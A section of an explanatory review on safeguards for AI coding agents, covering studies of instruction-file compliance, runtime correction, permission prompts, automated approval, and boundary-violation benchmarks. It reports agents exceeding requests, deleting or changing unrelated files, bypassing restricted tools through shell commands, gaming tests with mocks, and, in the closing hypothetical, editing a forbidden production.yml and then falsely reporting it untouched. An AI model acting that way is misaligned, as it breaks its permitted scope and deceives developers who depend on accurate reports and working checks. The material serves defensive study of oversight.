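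## How well the safeguards work

A rule in an instruction file can help an agent by telling it something it would otherwise have to guess, such as which command runs the tests, but only if the agent follows the rule. Researchers have tested whether instruction files help agents complete more tasks and whether agents follow them.

### Instruction files and completed tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects that had their own instruction files. Each agent attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file and with a model-generated file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but either change could be due to chance. The generated files also raised costs by 23% on average, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

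The agents generally followed the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which helps explain the extra cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that instruction files had no detectable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude and Codex. They could still have a modest benefit, because the study only rules out effects larger than 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex.

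Neither result rules out that instruction files help with unclear requests. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite every task as a detailed specification, which left less for an instruction file to clear up. Their tests checked whether the code worked but not whether it followed the project's conventions, which a developer may care about just as much.

### Whether agents obey the files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted instructions from real projects, had a model write a script to check each one, and ran the scripts on agents' commits. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Average compliance was 49.2% for instructions about testing and 63.6% for instructions about how to write the code.

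These figures are rough. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could score only 0% or 100%, although most instructions with five or more commits were also at one extreme. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that 27 did not check the instruction correctly. The scripts also checked only the finished work, so they couldn't show whether an agent had obeyed a rule such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for common mistakes in code).

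Whether an agent follows a rule can depend heavily on how the developer words it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks, requiring the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted the sessions in which every such function had the marker.

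| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function…" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions of the rule require the same comment. Sonnet 5 was able to add it, but did so in only 17.3% of sessions when the rule began with "Never". A plainer request would have prevented most of these violations, which a developer might mistake for defiance. The researchers tried only one sentence of each type, and this prohibition is an awkward way to ask for a comment. A ban on editing a file might work better.

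Even with the best wording, more than a fifth of Opus 5's sessions had a violation. Shortening the file may not help, since *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines. The paper recommends having the harness repeat important rules during a session and using other programs to check the result.

### Making an agent prove that it followed a rule

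In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that attaches each rule to the steps of the agent's plan where it applies. For rules the developer has marked as strict, the agent must submit evidence, such as the relevant code, before it can mark a step as complete. If any evidence is missing, the agent gets an error message listing the rules that still need it, which also puts those rules back into its recent context.

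The researchers tested Zoro on nine programming tasks, using the Cline agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers judged the code and the chat history. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were only in an instruction file, 68% when Zoro also attached them to the plan, and 80% when the agent also had to submit evidence.

Zoro helped most with rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action. Compliance with these rules rose from 35% to 87%, compared with a rise from 59% to 75% for rules about the code itself. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent can learn coding conventions from the existing code, but not when to ask permission.

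The full process used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. The researchers wrote the projects and rules themselves and ran each task only once per condition, so the gains may differ elsewhere. Zoro also relies on evidence the agent supplies, which makes false progress reports easier to catch but doesn't rule them out.

Agents sometimes obeyed a rule "to the letter" but missed its purpose, which Ma and colleagues attribute to ambiguities and loopholes in the rules. In a separate study with 12 users, participants rewrote 13 rules that the agent had applied incorrectly. The agent applied 12 of them correctly in the next task, so unclear wording probably caused many of the failures.

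### Correcting an agent during a run

*Wink* describes a system at Meta that corrects agents while they work. Every few steps, a second model reads the record of the session and looks for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the developer's instructions, getting stuck in a loop and repeatedly misusing a tool. If it finds one, it adds a note to the agent's context, such as an instruction to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. The developer doesn't see the note.

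Before introducing the system, the researchers used a model to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 sessions and found it in 29.2% of them. Agents failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of sessions, misused tools in 14.02%, made unrequested changes in 6.62% and got stuck in loops in 5.21%. Newer models did not improve in every category. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often.

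After an intervention, agents recovered in 90.93% of the sessions that needed one correction and 79.07% of those that needed several. A model judged recovery by whether the misbehaviour had stopped within the next 15 steps. Some agents would have recovered anyway, and the researchers saw some recover before a delayed note arrived.

Comparisons with uncorrected sessions show a smaller benefit. The system detected misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks when it only observed and in 15.14% when it also sent notes to the agent. In a 15-day trial on live work, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. When agents didn't recover, the most common reason (37%) was that they ignored the note, as they can also ignore a rule in an instruction file.

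### Permission prompts

An enforced permission can block an action whatever caused it, but a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities, as Jarmak points out in discussing a deleted database. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes files that combine both, with enforceable permissions at the top and written instructions below.

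Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it shows more initiative than the user wanted, makes an honest mistake, follows malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or pursues a goal of its own. In all four cases, the defence is to block the action. Anthropic calls only the last kind of agent "misaligned", which is a narrower use of the word than the 2021 definition. It says it doesn't currently see such agents in practice.

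Permissions are less reliable when the harness leaves the decision to a person. Anthropic reported in that post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that people approve without reading, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

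Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might be more careful. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

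### Automated approval

In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic began making this the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and it did as well late in a session as early on.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison was not controlled, and people may use auto mode for different kinds of work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

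The approving model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. It can still misread what the user wanted. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In the cases it missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A fixed ban on commands that overwrite history would apply regardless of how anyone interpreted the request.

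Automated approval also skips many actions. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without sending them to the approving model, because the developer can review those edits later. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a similar feature in Codex, runs only when the agent tries to do something that its sandbox or settings don't already allow. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent built to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

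### Boundary violations that task scores miss

An agent can complete its task and still do things nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* tests for this with about 7,400 tasks based on 115 real projects. The agents write functions, move or delete files, and run or test existing code. A program compares the files before and after each run to find changes outside the request. A language model reads the agent's log to judge what can't be seen in the files, such as whether the agent read the code it needed.

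The researchers tested ten combinations of agent and model, all with models from 2025. The table gives the lowest and highest violation rates.

| Violation | Writing code | Managing files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few files, or more than necessary | 22–33% | 19–68% | 51–99% |
| Creating an unrequested file | 0–10% | 0–7% | 3–79% |
| Changing an unrelated file | 0–3% | 0–22% | 0–30% |
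| Deleting a file that should have stayed | 0–1% | 4–24% | 0–4% |
| Changing the computer's setup unnecessarily | 0–10% | 1–16% | 1–53% |

The benchmark's highest rate of unintended changes to a function's body, 59.33%, counts only changes to the written description inside the function, because the agent was supposed to write the rest.

When asked to run or test code, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only 0.5% of the tasks, but it created unrequested files in 79.0% and unnecessarily changed the computer's setup in 28.0%. A task score would not reflect these side effects. Many of the files were probably leftover test scripts, which are untidy but not very dangerous.

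An agent's design can matter as much as its model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands and smolagents both failed about half of the running and testing tasks, but OpenHands changed the computer's setup unnecessarily in 53.0% of cases, compared with 11.0% for smolagents. The researchers partly blame an OpenHands tool that both reads and writes files, which lets the agent change files even when it only needs to read them.

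They also compared written rules with narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function. Written rules barely changed the average violation rate, which rose from 12.77% to 13.02% in smolagents and fell from 18.19% to 17.04% in OpenHands. The rules also made both agents fail more tasks. Narrower tools alone reduced the violation rate to 10.54% in smolagents and 15.79% in OpenHands.

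CODE-KIT worked best. It uses a model to select only the rules and tools that suit each task, and it reduced the average to 6.11% in smolagents and 12.31% in OpenHands. OpenHands still had its ordinary file editor and shell commands, so it could bypass the narrower tools.

### Tests and human review

Tests catch only the faults they cover, and agents can game them, as Rajan's patches showed. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes in which 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a payment service. Programmers often have good reasons to use mocks, but a test with a mock can pass even when the real component would fail.

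A reviewer can notice problems that the tests miss, but many changes get no independent review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 pull requests by agents merged in May and early June 2026. In 44.3% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change on GitHub. The share that nobody read is probably lower, because some developers may have read the agent's work before submitting it, which GitHub would not record. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor.

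Most of the professionals Huang and colleagues observed reviewed every change, but few of the developers Bappy and colleagues observed noticed security problems on their own. Reviewers can easily miss a fault they aren't looking for when the code looks reasonable and runs correctly.

A review also has to be able to stop a change. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, which can reject a change without stopping it, from effective reviews, which can block it.

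### A forbidden configuration file

Suppose a developer tells an agent not to touch `production.yml`, which holds settings for a live website. While fixing a slow page, the agent raises a time limit in that file. In its final report, it claims it left the configuration alone.

| Safeguard | Does it prevent the edit? | Does it reveal the edit? | Does it reverse the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban | Not in this case | No | No |
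| Approval prompt | If the developer reads it and refuses | If the developer reads it | No |
| Automated approval | Probably not | No | No |
| Permission rule for the file | Yes, unless the agent can change it another way | Any refused attempt may appear in the log | No |
| Sandbox where the file is read-only | Yes | Any failed attempt may appear in the log | No |
| Tests | No | Only if they check the time limit | No |
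| Reading the diff | No | Yes, if version control tracks the file | No |
| Version control | No | Through the diff | Yes, if it tracks the file |

If the harness dropped the ban when it shortened the conversation, putting the ban in an instruction file might have been enough to prevent the edit. If the agent still had the ban in its context, repeating it would have been less likely to help. A technical block could have prevented the edit in either case.

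The block has to cover every way of changing the file. An agent that can't use its editing tool on `production.yml` may still be able to change it with a shell command, much as OpenHands could bypass its narrower tools. A sandbox that makes the file read-only would stop both methods, provided the agent can't alter the sandbox.

Claude Code's auto mode wouldn't check an ordinary edit to this file, because the file is inside the project, but it would check a shell command that made the same change. A system like the one at Meta might notice that the edit broke the instruction, but probably only afterward, and it would notify the agent without telling the developer.

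The developer can find out that the report is false without asking the agent. If version control tracks the file, the diff will show the new time limit. The developer can also set up an automatic check to block any merge that changes `production.yml`, so nobody has to remember to look.

Many projects keep settings files out of version control because they contain passwords. The diff would not show changes to these files, and the developer would need another copy to restore them. Claude Code saves a copy before it edits a file, but there may be no copy if a shell command changed the file.

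Restoring the file may not undo the damage. If the agent had changed the database address instead of a time limit and then deployed the website, new orders might have gone to the wrong database. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery where the agent can't reach them. That would protect the backups, but the developer would still have to find the misplaced orders and move them.
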